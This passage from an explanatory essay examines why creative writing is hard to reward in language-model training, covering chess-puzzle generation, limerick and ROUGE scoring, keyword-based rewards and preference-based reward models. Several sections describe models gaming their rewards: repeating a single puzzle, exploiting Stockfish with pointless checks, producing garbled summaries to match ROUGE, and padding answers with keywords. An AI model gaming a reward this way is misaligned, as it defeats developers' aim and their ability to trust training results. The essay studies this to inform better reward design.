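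Preparing a check can take a lot of work. DeepSeek-AI collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that don't publish their tests, and had a language model write programs to generate new tests. The team threw out tests that correct solutions failed, and from the rest kept those that incorrect solutions failed. This filtering required solutions already known to be correct or incorrect, so a developer who wanted to build a test for poems the same way would need poems known for certain to be good or bad.

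Even when answers can be checked, progress can be slow because each check takes too long. DeepSeek-AI gives this as the reason it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3. Faster computers or better test systems can solve that problem, but not the problem with poetry. A reader can already finish a sonnet in a minute, and the difficulty is deciding whose opinion should count.

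### Did the laboratories simply work less on writing?

A simpler explanation for weak writing is that AI companies put their effort elsewhere. At an OpenAI developer event in January 2026, someone asked chief executive Sam Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and had "limited bandwidth" for the rest.

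The difficulty of checking prose can't explain this decline by itself. Good prose was just as hard to check when OpenAI built GPT-4.5, yet users preferred that model's writing. Something else must have changed, plausibly the company's priorities. Altman knew those priorities, though he also had a reason to present the problem as a temporary choice. The complaints came from users, not from a controlled comparison.

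Karpathy has since given more weight to the labs' priorities. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes a talk in which Karpathy said that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing." His example was chess, which was equally checkable for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 played better, and Karpathy linked the improvement to what OpenAI had put into the training data.

A skill can also get worse when training neglects it. In DeepSeek's experiment on language switching, the model's language consistency declined during training on other tasks until the team rewarded it. If the same happens to clarity or style, a company that trains a model heavily on code could unintentionally make its prose worse. There is no direct evidence that this happened to GPT-5.2, but it would fit both the complaints and Altman's explanation.

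Altman's promise that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5 offers a rough test of the explanation by priorities. Reviewers at the online publication Every found GPT-5.5, a model released between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, better at writing than any OpenAI model they had used "since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o." This suggests a recovery, but the wording doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 wrote better than the two older models. Every also isn't fully independent, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* quotes Every's founder praising the model's programming. Another review, *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions*, found improvements mainly in raw intelligence and in "well-specified coding and agent tasks."

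Every's review also shows why writing is harder to manage as a priority. The review reported that GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 on the publication's own programming test, compared with the low 30s for a competing model and the high 80s or low 90s for experienced engineers, but for writing it gave only the testers' impression. A company that can score its coding model after each change can see which changes helped, but it may need weeks of reader complaints to learn that something went wrong with the model's prose.

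Both explanations can therefore be true, and each can strengthen the other. A company with limited staff and computing power has good reason to use them where it can measure progress, so checkability influences its priorities. Those priorities then determine which skills improve, even among the checkable ones. With more attention, a company could bring a model's prose back to an earlier standard by using better examples or training it briefly on preferences.

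DeepSeek-AI's experience, however, suggests that priorities aren't the whole explanation. The company included creative writing, editing and role-playing in its reinforcement learning, but limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because it didn't trust them for longer. That was one company's decision in early 2025, with a reward model that had learned from another AI's judgments. A better reward might have supported more training, but a company can't get one just by deciding to work harder on writing.

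## Why is there no formula for a good poem?

The most direct way to reward a model for good writing would be to list the qualities that make a text good and program a computer to measure them. Google DeepMind has tried this on a smaller problem, chess puzzles, in which the solver must find the winning move in a given position. The rules determine whether the position is legal, and a chess engine can find the winning move, but neither determines whether anyone will enjoy solving the puzzle. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah et al., 2025) describes an attempt to train a model to compose puzzles that are novel, surprising and beautiful.

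### A reward for surprising puzzles

The team first trained a network by imitation on about 4.4 million puzzles from the chess website Lichess. The network writes a position as a string of symbols, one at a time, much as a language model writes text. The team then switched to reinforcement learning and rewarded positions that passed two tests:

- **Uniqueness:** Only one move should win. The engine Stockfish estimates the player's chance of winning after the best move and after the second-best move, and the two estimates have to differ by at least 0.5.
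- **Counter-intuitiveness:** The winning move should look wrong at first. Stockfish searches the position to greater and greater depth, and the score depends mostly on how deep it has to go before it finds the solution. A solution that captures valuable pieces scores slightly lower.

A position that passed both tests earned 1, any other legal position earned 0, and an illegal one earned −2.

Stockfish supplies precise numbers, but somebody had to decide which of them indicate surprise. The team collected 39 positions it considered counter-intuitive and 45 it didn't, then searched for the weights that best separated the two groups. On 41 other positions, the resulting formula's ranking scored 0.74, where 1 is perfect. The formula therefore depends on the team's taste as well as on the engine.

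The reward did not include beauty. The team wrote programs to detect themes that players often find beautiful, such as sacrifices, but used them only to sort finished puzzles.

### How the model gamed the reward

At first, the team trained on this reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. Within several hundred steps, the average reward rose toward 1 because the model had found one puzzle that passed both tests and kept producing it. With more training, it produced mostly illegal positions. A larger entropy bonus prevented the repetition, but the model crowded the board with extra pieces and the reward never rose above zero.

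The model also exploited Stockfish by composing positions in which the defender could give a series of pointless checks. These checks made the puzzles harder for the engine without making them more interesting.

The team responded with more rules. To earn the reward, a puzzle now had to differ from earlier ones by about six pieces and in the first move of its solution, and the model's entropy while writing it had to be high enough. Boards with more of any piece than a player has at the start of a game earned nothing. The team also penalized the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. This penalty kept the model close to what it had learned from Lichess. Finally, the team mixed good Lichess puzzles into the training.

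With these changes, the share of the model's positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% in the Lichess collection. The share with a unique solution stayed at around 20%, so the gain came from more positions being counter-intuitive.

### What the experts thought

Eight strong players then rated 40 puzzles from 0 to 3, ten from each of four sources, in random order.

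| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet of AI puzzles that people picked by hand | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, picked by a program | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

Reinforcement learning produced better puzzles than it started with, but they were not as good as those in chess books. They also had the lowest average for realism, despite the rules meant to keep them realistic. Only the booklet beat the books, and its puzzles came from several of the team's methods, not just reinforcement learning. With ten puzzles per source, its 0.09 lead in creativity is too small to mean much, though its lead in fun is larger.

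All 40 puzzles passed the tests for uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness. Without the rules on novelty, each would have earned the same reward of 1, yet their average ratings for fun ranged from 1.49 to 2.56. Training on that reward couldn't have taught the model what made the best puzzles more fun.

The score used in the counter-intuitiveness test has a similar limit. It seems to capture what makes a puzzle hard better than what makes people like it. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, Feng and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.34) between the score and a puzzle's difficulty, but almost none (0.02) with its popularity among users.

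Three well-known authorities on chess puzzles also reviewed the booklet, and *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) includes their comments. The reviews were mostly positive, but the experts found some positions trivial or unrealistic. Grandmaster Jonathan Levitt wrote that the endgame compositions were "not yet at a prize-winning level."

The experts rarely chose the same favorites. In the one puzzle they all admired, White sacrifices both rooks to make time for a quiet queen move into the corner. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler said he loses interest when one side's pieces are clearly misplaced, yet this puzzle begins with White's queen out of position. A program that applied his rule literally might have rejected a puzzle he liked.

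### Scoring a limerick

A limerick should be easier to score than most poems because its form is so strict. It has five lines that rhyme AABBA, which means that lines 1, 2 and 5 rhyme with each other, and so do lines 3 and 4. A program can check this with a pronouncing dictionary, which lists the sounds in each word. Suppose it awards up to eight points:

- one point for each line of the right length, which is eight or nine syllables in lines 1, 2 and 5, and five or six in lines 3 and 4
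- one point each if line 2 rhymes with line 1, line 5 with line 1, and line 4 with line 3.

Two words count as a rhyme if they sound the same from the last stressed vowel onward and differ just before it. This limerick gets full marks:

> The Tuesday was folding a chair
> Whose window had swallowed the square,
> So seven was wet
> And purple in debt
> Till gravel subtracted the air.

The lines have 8, 8, 5, 5 and 8 syllables, and all three rhymes are perfect. The limerick would also pass a check on its rhythm, because the stresses fall where they should. Replacing "gravel" with "parsnips" would leave the score unchanged, since the program measures only sound. Limericks have a long tradition of nonsense, and some readers may enjoy this one, but their enjoyment would not affect its score of 8.

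Suppose a policy in training writes this nonsense limerick and a witty one with one line a syllable too long. The nonsense one scores 8 and the witty one 7, so the update makes the nonsense more likely. Once the policy has mastered the form, every attempt scores 8, and training does nothing to make its limericks wittier.

The same rhyme check would mark down some of the most admired poems in English. In "'Hope' is the thing with feathers," Emily Dickinson pairs "soul" with "all." This is a *slant rhyme*, which the check would reject because the final consonants match but the vowels don't. "Because I could not stop for Death" has another slant rhyme, "chill" and "tulle." It also rhymes "ground" with itself, which would fail because the words are identical.

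Dickinson's first editors also preferred exact rhymes. When they published that poem in 1890, four years after her death, they left out the stanza with "chill" and "tulle" and changed the second "ground" to "mound." The edited version would score higher on a rhyme check, but modern editions restore Dickinson's wording.

A programmer could relax the rule and accept any two words that end in the same consonant. "Soul" and "all" would pass, but so would "chair" and "door" in a limerick, where most readers would hear a mistake. The sounds alone don't determine whether a slant rhyme suits the poem.

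### Training models on rhyme and meter

Few researchers seem to have used rhyme or meter as a reward for reinforcement learning. One example is *LyriCAR* (2025), a system for translating song lyrics, whose developers used GRPO to train an open model on four scores: keeping the markers between sentences, matching a target number of syllables, rhyming, and text quality. They evidently didn't expect rhyme and length to be enough for a good translation.

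Even the rhyme score requires choosing what kind of verse to favor. *LyriCAR* averages the similarity between each sentence's rhyme and the next one's. If a rhyming pair counts as 1 and any other pair as 0, five lines that all rhyme score 1, while a perfect limerick scores 0.5 because only two of its four neighboring pairs rhyme. This measure may suit song lyrics, but it would push a limerick writer toward a single rhyme throughout.

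Other projects handle form differently. The poetry generators PoeLM and ByGPT5 take the desired rhyme and meter as part of their input, according to *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the sounds of Chinese. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), a program checks the rhymes in a model's Greek verse so that the model can revise its draft. Its developers plan to try using the program's results as a training reward.

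In *Shaer*, Abbas, Fakih and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 116,032 poems labeled by meter to build a generator of classical Arabic poetry. The generator used the right basic meter 95% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same model before training. The team measured meter automatically, but also had human readers and three AI judges evaluate the poems.

A reward for form could still be useful, because models don't always handle form well. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers spent seven months teaching a model to write Hebrew poetry through instructions and feedback in its prompts. It learned to write coherent free verse, but they couldn't teach it consistent rhyme and meter. A rhyme checker could have scored its attempts at rhyme, but not its free verse.

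### Training summarizers on word overlap

ROUGE, a family of scores for evaluating summaries, is a better-tested example of a formula for writing. Researchers often use it to compare a summary with a reference written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If the reference is "the cat slept on the mat" and the summary is "the cat on the mat slept," ROUGE-1 matches all six words, but ROUGE-L matches only five.

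*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE-L as a reward for summarizing news articles. At each training step, the model wrote one summary by picking words at random according to their probabilities, and another by always taking the most probable word. The difference between their scores was the advantage. The team compared a model trained by imitation, one trained further on ROUGE alone, and one trained further on imitation and ROUGE together. For 100 articles, five people rated each model's summary from 1 to 10.

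| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both at once | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE scores but the worst summaries. Readability fell by more than a third. Relevance fell too, so the less readable summaries didn't have better content.

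One of its summaries, about the racing driver Jenson Button, shows how this happened. In the reference summary, Button had failed to start a race in Bahrain, and Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg all season. The model wrote "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." and then broke down into fragments such as "In 11 races" and "And." Its summary wrongly has Button finishing ahead of Rosberg in Bahrain, but the words match the reference, so it scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1. The imitation-trained model's summary of the same article scored 41.6.

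Switching to ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighboring words, didn't solve the problem. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

Rewarding ROUGE did help when the model also kept learning from examples. The model trained on both beat the imitation-only model on all four measures, probably because imitation kept its sentences fluent while the reward improved their content. The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and higher human ratings as if both described one model, but the score belongs to the model whose summaries people found least readable.

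Later researchers took the warning seriously. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because the model's summaries were hard to read. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with rewards for covering important information and for claims that follow logically from a given text. The combination outperformed ROUGE alone, and human raters preferred its summaries to those of an earlier model trained without reinforcement learning.

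### Taking the checks from a good answer

A newer method also compares each answer with a reference, but only on selected points. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, call it RLVRR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. A language model reads a good answer to a request and prepares two kinds of checks before training begins:

- For content, it lists the key points and picks a few keywords for each. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference.
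- For style, it writes short programs that check properties such as length and formatting.

The reward is the average of the two scores. The content score resembles ROUGE-L but counts only keywords. For each key point, the program finds the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, then divides its length by the number of keywords in whichever text has more.

Suppose the keywords for one point are "harvest," "frost" and "silence." An answer that uses each once, in that order, scores 1. An answer that uses "harvest" three times before the other two has five keywords and scores 3/5, or 0.6. The division therefore discourages repeating keywords to raise the score.

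When the team scored answers only by the share of keywords they contained, the model wrote extremely long answers to fit in as many as possible. Its average score on five tests of following open-ended instructions fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

| Training | Examples | Average, smaller model | Average, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitation | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
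| Reinforcement learning on BLEU, another word-overlap score | 10,000 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR did better than imitation trained on ten times as many examples, though only by 0.6 and 1.3 points. Computing its rewards added less than 1% to the training time, compared with about 8% for a reward model. Its answers remained about as varied as those of a model trained with a reward model.

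These tests cover general requests, where a good answer usually has to mention certain facts, but a good poem doesn't have to. If the reference is an autumn poem about harvest, frost and silence, an equally good one about a child's lost glove gets no points for content. An answer that improves on the reference gets no credit for the improvements, and it loses points if it leaves out the keywords. Jiang and colleagues measure tone only indirectly, through the keywords.

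### Turning criteria into code

Developers can also start from a list of criteria instead of a reference. They often give the list to an AI judge as a rubric, but a language model can also turn it into programs that score the text without a judge. *Compiling the Subjective* (Chauhan, 2026) describes one such method, Judge Code-guided RL, in which a coding model writes scoring programs for each request and training uses only the programs' results.

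Chauhan reports that this method scored 70.05 on creative writing tests, compared with 72.72 for training with a language model as the judge. Training with the programs was more than twice as fast. The method also works when the programs check only one of nine criteria per attempt, chosen at random. On average, a randomly chosen criterion gives the same score as all nine, so the updates point in the same direction but with more noise. Neither version accounts for criteria missing from the list.

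*Codifying the Judge* (2026) tested how well such programs agree with existing judgments. Groups of programs picked the better of two answers in five collections of general requests. When the model that wrote the programs had a rubric to guide it, their picks matched those judgments between 68% and 89% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with about 50% for guessing. Stronger models wrote better programs. On one collection, accuracy was 73% with GPT-4o's programs and 81% with Claude Opus 4.6's.

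The programs are accurate enough to be useful for sorting large numbers of answers, but a training reward has to meet a higher standard because training reinforces any systematic mistake in them. Chauhan calls the programs' execution "non-hackable," which is too optimistic. The keyword counter in the RLVRR experiment was also a fixed program, and the model learned to exploit it. The judge-code method itself includes penalties for wordiness, which would hardly be necessary if the programs couldn't be gamed.

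Chauhan also points out that nobody tested whether criteria such as "emotional resonance" can be turned into code. A program can count words for feelings, but it would then give a lower reward to a poem about grief that never names the emotion, even though that poem may be more moving.

### Conditions and qualities

Formulas work well for requirements that a work has to meet and that people can state in advance and check separately from the rest of it. A limerick has to rhyme, a chess puzzle needs a single solution, and the text on a slide has to fit inside its box. A work that fails one of these requirements has a definite fault, however good it is otherwise.

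The qualities that make a text good are hard to isolate because they depend on the rest of the text. An inexact rhyme can sound right in one poem and careless in another, so a formula that gives exact rhyme a fixed number of points can't suit both. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in open-ended writing generally. There are many relevant criteria, often unstated, and the best way to combine them varies by request.

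Whether a feature is required or a matter of taste depends on the task. A student whose teacher has asked for a limerick needs exact rhymes, but Dickinson was free to ignore them. A developer can therefore write reliable checks more easily for a particular request than for poetry as a whole.

None of this proves that a formula for good poems is impossible. But people can recognize quality without being able to write down a rule for it, as Sadler did with the misplaced queen. Veeriah and colleagues relied on this ability when choosing positions for their booklet. Programs ranked about 4 million positions by reward and sorted them by theme, then people chose the ones they liked from the top 50 for each theme.

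## Can readers' judgments be turned into a reward?

Developers can show a reader two outputs for the same request and record which one the reader prefers, without asking for a rule that explains the choice. The result is a *preference pair*. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. In one answer, astronauts use a spacecraft to descend to the surface and collect samples. In the other, people build a special rocket and come home safely to tell everyone what they saw. Both answers are accurate, but most people would probably choose the second for a child.

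A reward model learns from thousands of such pairs, and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It can work only if readers agree to some extent and a neural network can learn what they agree on.

### How often do readers agree?

Summaries are fairly easy to judge, because a reader can compare them with the original. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), paid workers chose between summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even the researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

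A reward model can match a reader's choice more often than another reader does. Suppose three quarters of readers prefer the first text in every pair. Two readers then agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a model that always picks the majority's favorite matches 75% of readers. By the same arithmetic, if readers agree 73% of the time, such a model could match about 84% of individual choices.

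With fiction and poetry, the answer depends more on which readers a developer asks. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024) had ten experts in creative writing apply 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 short stories. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and language models from 2023 wrote the rest. The models' stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests as the professionals' stories.

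Lay readers rated a model of the same period much more favorably. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet, such as Emily Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. The readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities and gave the AI poems higher ratings on average. Readers who were told that a poem came from AI rated it lower, even if a person had written it. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. A reward model trained on these readers' ratings would tend to score ChatGPT's imitations above the famous poets' own work.

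Those two studies used different texts, so they can't show directly that experts and lay readers disagree. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both groups judge the same passages. Trained writers and AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers compared the results without knowing who wrote them. When the models worked only from a prompt, experts strongly preferred the human writers, while lay readers had no clear preference. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages too. The gap between expert and lay taste therefore depends on the writing being judged.

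Psychologists who study creativity turn expert opinion into a measurement with the *consensual assessment technique*, which Teresa Amabile described in 1982. Several experts independently rate a set of poems by comparing them with one another, without a list of criteria, and the researcher averages their ratings. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that experts agree about prose and poetry well enough for a model to learn from them. But *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) points to low agreement among the people who evaluate creative writing.

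Both can be right, because a panel's average is steadier than any one member's opinion. Suppose the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of 0.3, which is weak. The average ratings of two panels of ten such judges would have a correlation of 10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81. A panel can produce a dependable ranking even though its members often disagree, but each poem then needs ten ratings.

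Adding more readers doesn't turn lay taste into expert taste, however. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) compared ten experts' ratings of 205 poems with those of 106 non-experts. The non-experts agreed little with one another, and their ratings didn't match the experts'. A developer therefore has to decide whose taste the reward should represent before collecting preference pairs.

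### From choices to scores

A preference pair records only which text won, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number for each text. Most reward models get from one to the other with a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here *rA* and *rB* are the scores of the two texts, and P is the probability that a reader prefers A. If three of four readers prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.

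| Share of readers who prefer A | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

Elo ratings in chess follow the same rule on a different scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to a gap of about 2.30.

To build a reward model for stories, Fein and colleagues started with an existing language model and added a final layer that produces one number for a whole story. The network scores the two stories in a pair separately. Training then changes its parameters to reduce this loss:

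loss = −log P(preferred story beats the other)

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives both stories the same score, 0.29 if the preferred story leads by 1.10, and 1.39 if it trails by 1.10. Training on each recorded choice raises the preferred story's score relative to the other's. The size of the change is proportional to 1 − P, so it is larger when the network gave the reader's choice a low probability.

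Suppose four readers compare the same two poems and three choose A. When the network's probability for A reaches 0.75, each choice of A pushes the gap between the poems' scores up with a force of 0.25, and the one choice of B pushes it down with a force of 0.75. These forces cancel, so the gap stays at 1.10. The network has learned how the readers split, although each reader only picked a favorite. In practice, a pair often has just one recorded choice, so the network has to infer the split from similar pairs.

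The rule uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would change none of the predictions. A score of 7 therefore means only that readers would probably choose the poem over one with a score of 6, not that the poem is good. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each reward.

### What a single score erases

Suppose half of all readers love an experimental poem and the other half hate it. When they compare it with a competent, conventional poem, the first half choose the experimental poem and the second half the conventional one, so the gap is 0. The gap is also 0 for two forgettable poems that nobody can tell apart, because readers choose at random. An editor might publish both poems in the first case and neither in the second. But in both cases the two poems get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either.

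Pooling everyone's choices into one score erases the pattern in each reader's choices. If the same people repeatedly choose experimental poems, their taste is real and a developer could model it separately.

The score also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If six readers in ten slightly prefer poem A and the other four love poem B, A still scores 0.41 higher. A policy that writes both kinds of poem always gets a higher reward for poems like A, so training gradually makes poems like B rarer, even though four readers in ten love them.

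Group preferences don't always fit on a single scale, either. Suppose one reader ranks three poems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The rule's best fit gives all three poems the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair, although the readers actually split two to one.

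Researchers often remove divisive works before training or testing a model. Fein and colleagues dropped pairs of stories whose vote counts were close. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favored the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Such filters remove careless judgments, but they also remove works that readers seriously disagree about. The accuracy figures for these reward models therefore apply to pairs with a fairly clear favorite.

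### If AlphaGo had learned from opinions

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo on people's preferences. People would say which of two Go positions they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model could imitate this "vibe check," and AlphaGo would train to reach positions the model scored highly. Karpathy thinks this wouldn't have worked nearly as well as training on wins. In a passage Willison quotes, Karpathy says reward models for language work the same way, as "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans."

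AlphaGo Zero also used a learned estimate to evaluate positions, but the results of finished games kept correcting that estimate. In Karpathy's version, if a position that people liked kept leading to losses, those losses would not correct the reward model.

His argument fits some kinds of writing better than others. It fits his example of a question about a failed software installation, because an answer can look convincing and still not fix the installation, just as an attractive Go position can be lost. It fits less well with his example of telling a joke. If everyone laughs, it's hard to say what further result could show they were wrong to find it funny.

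A poem may be more like the joke. If its purpose is to move readers, their judgments are the result itself. The reward model is still a proxy, because it can predict those judgments incorrectly. A reader's quick choice between two poems may also differ from the one they would make after knowing both for a year.

One can also argue that a popular preference can be mistaken. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the philosopher David Hume held that practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice make some people better critics, and that the joint verdict of such critics sets the standard. On this view, only better judges can show that a popular preference is wrong. A reward model trained on the taste of Dickinson's first editors would have favored their "corrected" rhymes, and poetry has no match result that would have exposed the error.

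A policy trained on readers' choices can come to write better than those readers, because it's easier to recognize a good poem than to write one. But it earns no reward for a quality they don't notice. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, was rewarded for winning, so it could discover and learn moves that experts disliked.

### How well do models predict literary taste?

Several groups have tested whether models can pick the stories that people prefer. Fein and colleagues used votes from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Li and colleagues used the choices of professional screenwriters. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the best of four stories, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

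| Test | Guessing | Best existing model | Best model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, Reddit votes | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| Li and colleagues, screenwriters | 50% | 62.0% | 68.3% |
| Xia and colleagues, best of four | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

Training on judgments of stories helped in each test. Readers' tastes in fiction are therefore somewhat predictable, and general-purpose models don't fully capture them.

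Fein and colleagues had to clean the Reddit votes to get their result. A story posted early has more time to collect votes, so they paired stories only when the one with more votes had been posted later. The preferred story was also longer in 65% of the pairs. To keep the model from rewarding length, the team removed pairs until the winner was the shorter story as often as the longer one. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Much larger but less filtered collections produced worse models. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy leveled off at 65%. When the team didn't balance lengths, it leveled off at 70%, and the model usually gave the longer story the higher score.

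One pair comes from a request for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In the preferred story, a singer pulls back velvet curtains, performs to thunderous applause, and then reaches for the shampoo. The other story describes a fight between God and Satan that ends with blood on the walls of an asylum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the preferred stories often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline.

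They also looked for features that predicted the winner across the whole collection. Stories were more likely to win if they included a character's inner thoughts, witty dialogue or playful references to their own storytelling, and less likely if they had sustained first-person narration or long explanations of an invented world. These preferences may reflect the forum's tastes as much as what makes fiction good, since many admired novels have a first-person narrator.

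The 78% figure measures how well the reward model judges stories people wrote on that forum. In training, the reward model would have to judge stories written by a language model. To test this, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and between 10 and 13 people compared the two. They preferred the reward model's top pick only 56.4% of the time.

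Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that their model works on new stories, but the evidence is weak because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two random ones. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, 56.4% corresponds to a gap of only about 0.26. From the percentage alone, we can't tell whether the reward model is poor at judging AI stories or readers disagreed so much about these stories that no model could have done much better.

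The model did no better on four of five tests based on expert judgments, mostly of AI-written and edited text. It scored between 47% and 54% on those four and 67% on the fifth. Training on Reddit users' votes on human stories evidently doesn't teach a model which AI drafts experts prefer.

Xia and colleagues also found that, in comparisons between stories by people and by AI, existing reward models did much worse when the correct answer was a human story. This suggests that the models tend to score AI writing higher. One picked the correct story only 14.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Training a policy on such a reward would do little to make it write more like a person.

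The test itself may be biased the other way. In 509 of its 1,133 groups, the correct answer is the one human story among three AI stories. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was best, asked annotators to confirm it, and dropped 91 doubtful cases. A program that could recognize human writing but could not judge quality would get those 509 right and, by guessing, about a quarter of the others, scoring about 59%.

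Their own reward model shows how easily a model can learn such a shortcut in training. At first, the team used human stories as winners and AI stories as losers, and the model scored below 30% on the test. They suspect that it had learned superficial differences between the two. For the final version, they replaced many of the human winners with AI stories written by a model that had been given a person's continuation of the plot. Even then, the stories the reward model selected varied more in sentence length than the stories that were supposed to win. Since varied sentence length is typical of human prose, Xia and colleagues suspect that the model still treats it as a sign of quality.

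In another experiment, all the stories came from the same AI model, so a reward model couldn't do well by recognizing human writing. Annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and each reward model selected the story it scored highest. Annotators ranked the new model's selection below a competitor's in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence than the main test that the new model learned something about quality.

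### When mistakes no longer give the answer away

Ying and colleagues wanted to test how well reward models judge style and creativity when neither of two texts contains an obvious mistake. They collected responses to creative requests from 20 language models and removed about 15% because they had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the request. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish. The resulting test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of responses in English and 600 in Chinese.

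Conventional reward models, which give each text a single score, chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average. General-purpose language models acting as judges did so 53.9% of the time. By comparison, Ying and colleagues say reward models reach 95% on the objective parts of RewardBench, a standard test that emphasizes detecting unsafe answers, factual errors and failures to follow instructions.

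We would expect such a fall if the models mostly detect mistakes. Suppose that in 60% of pairs, one response contains an obvious mistake and people always choose the other. A model that detects every mistake but can't otherwise tell which response people prefer gets those pairs right and guesses correctly on half of the remaining 40%, for an accuracy of 80%. If a researcher removes every pair with a mistake, the same model drops to 50%. It is no worse at detecting mistakes, but it has to guess on all the pairs that remain.

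Two language models took both this test and the Reddit test, and both scored lower on this one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% on the Reddit stories and 49.3% on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.0% and 56.6%. Mistakes are a less convincing explanation for this difference, because Fein and colleagues found that bad grammar and incoherence were not typical of the losing Reddit stories, and they had balanced the lengths. The two tests also differ in who wrote the texts and who judged them. AI responses to the same request may resemble one another more than human stories do, which would make the better one harder to pick.

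The average for conventional reward models also calls for some caution, because Ying and colleagues tested only four, and one of them, AceMath, was designed to judge mathematics. AceMath's English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average, which looks like a copying error.

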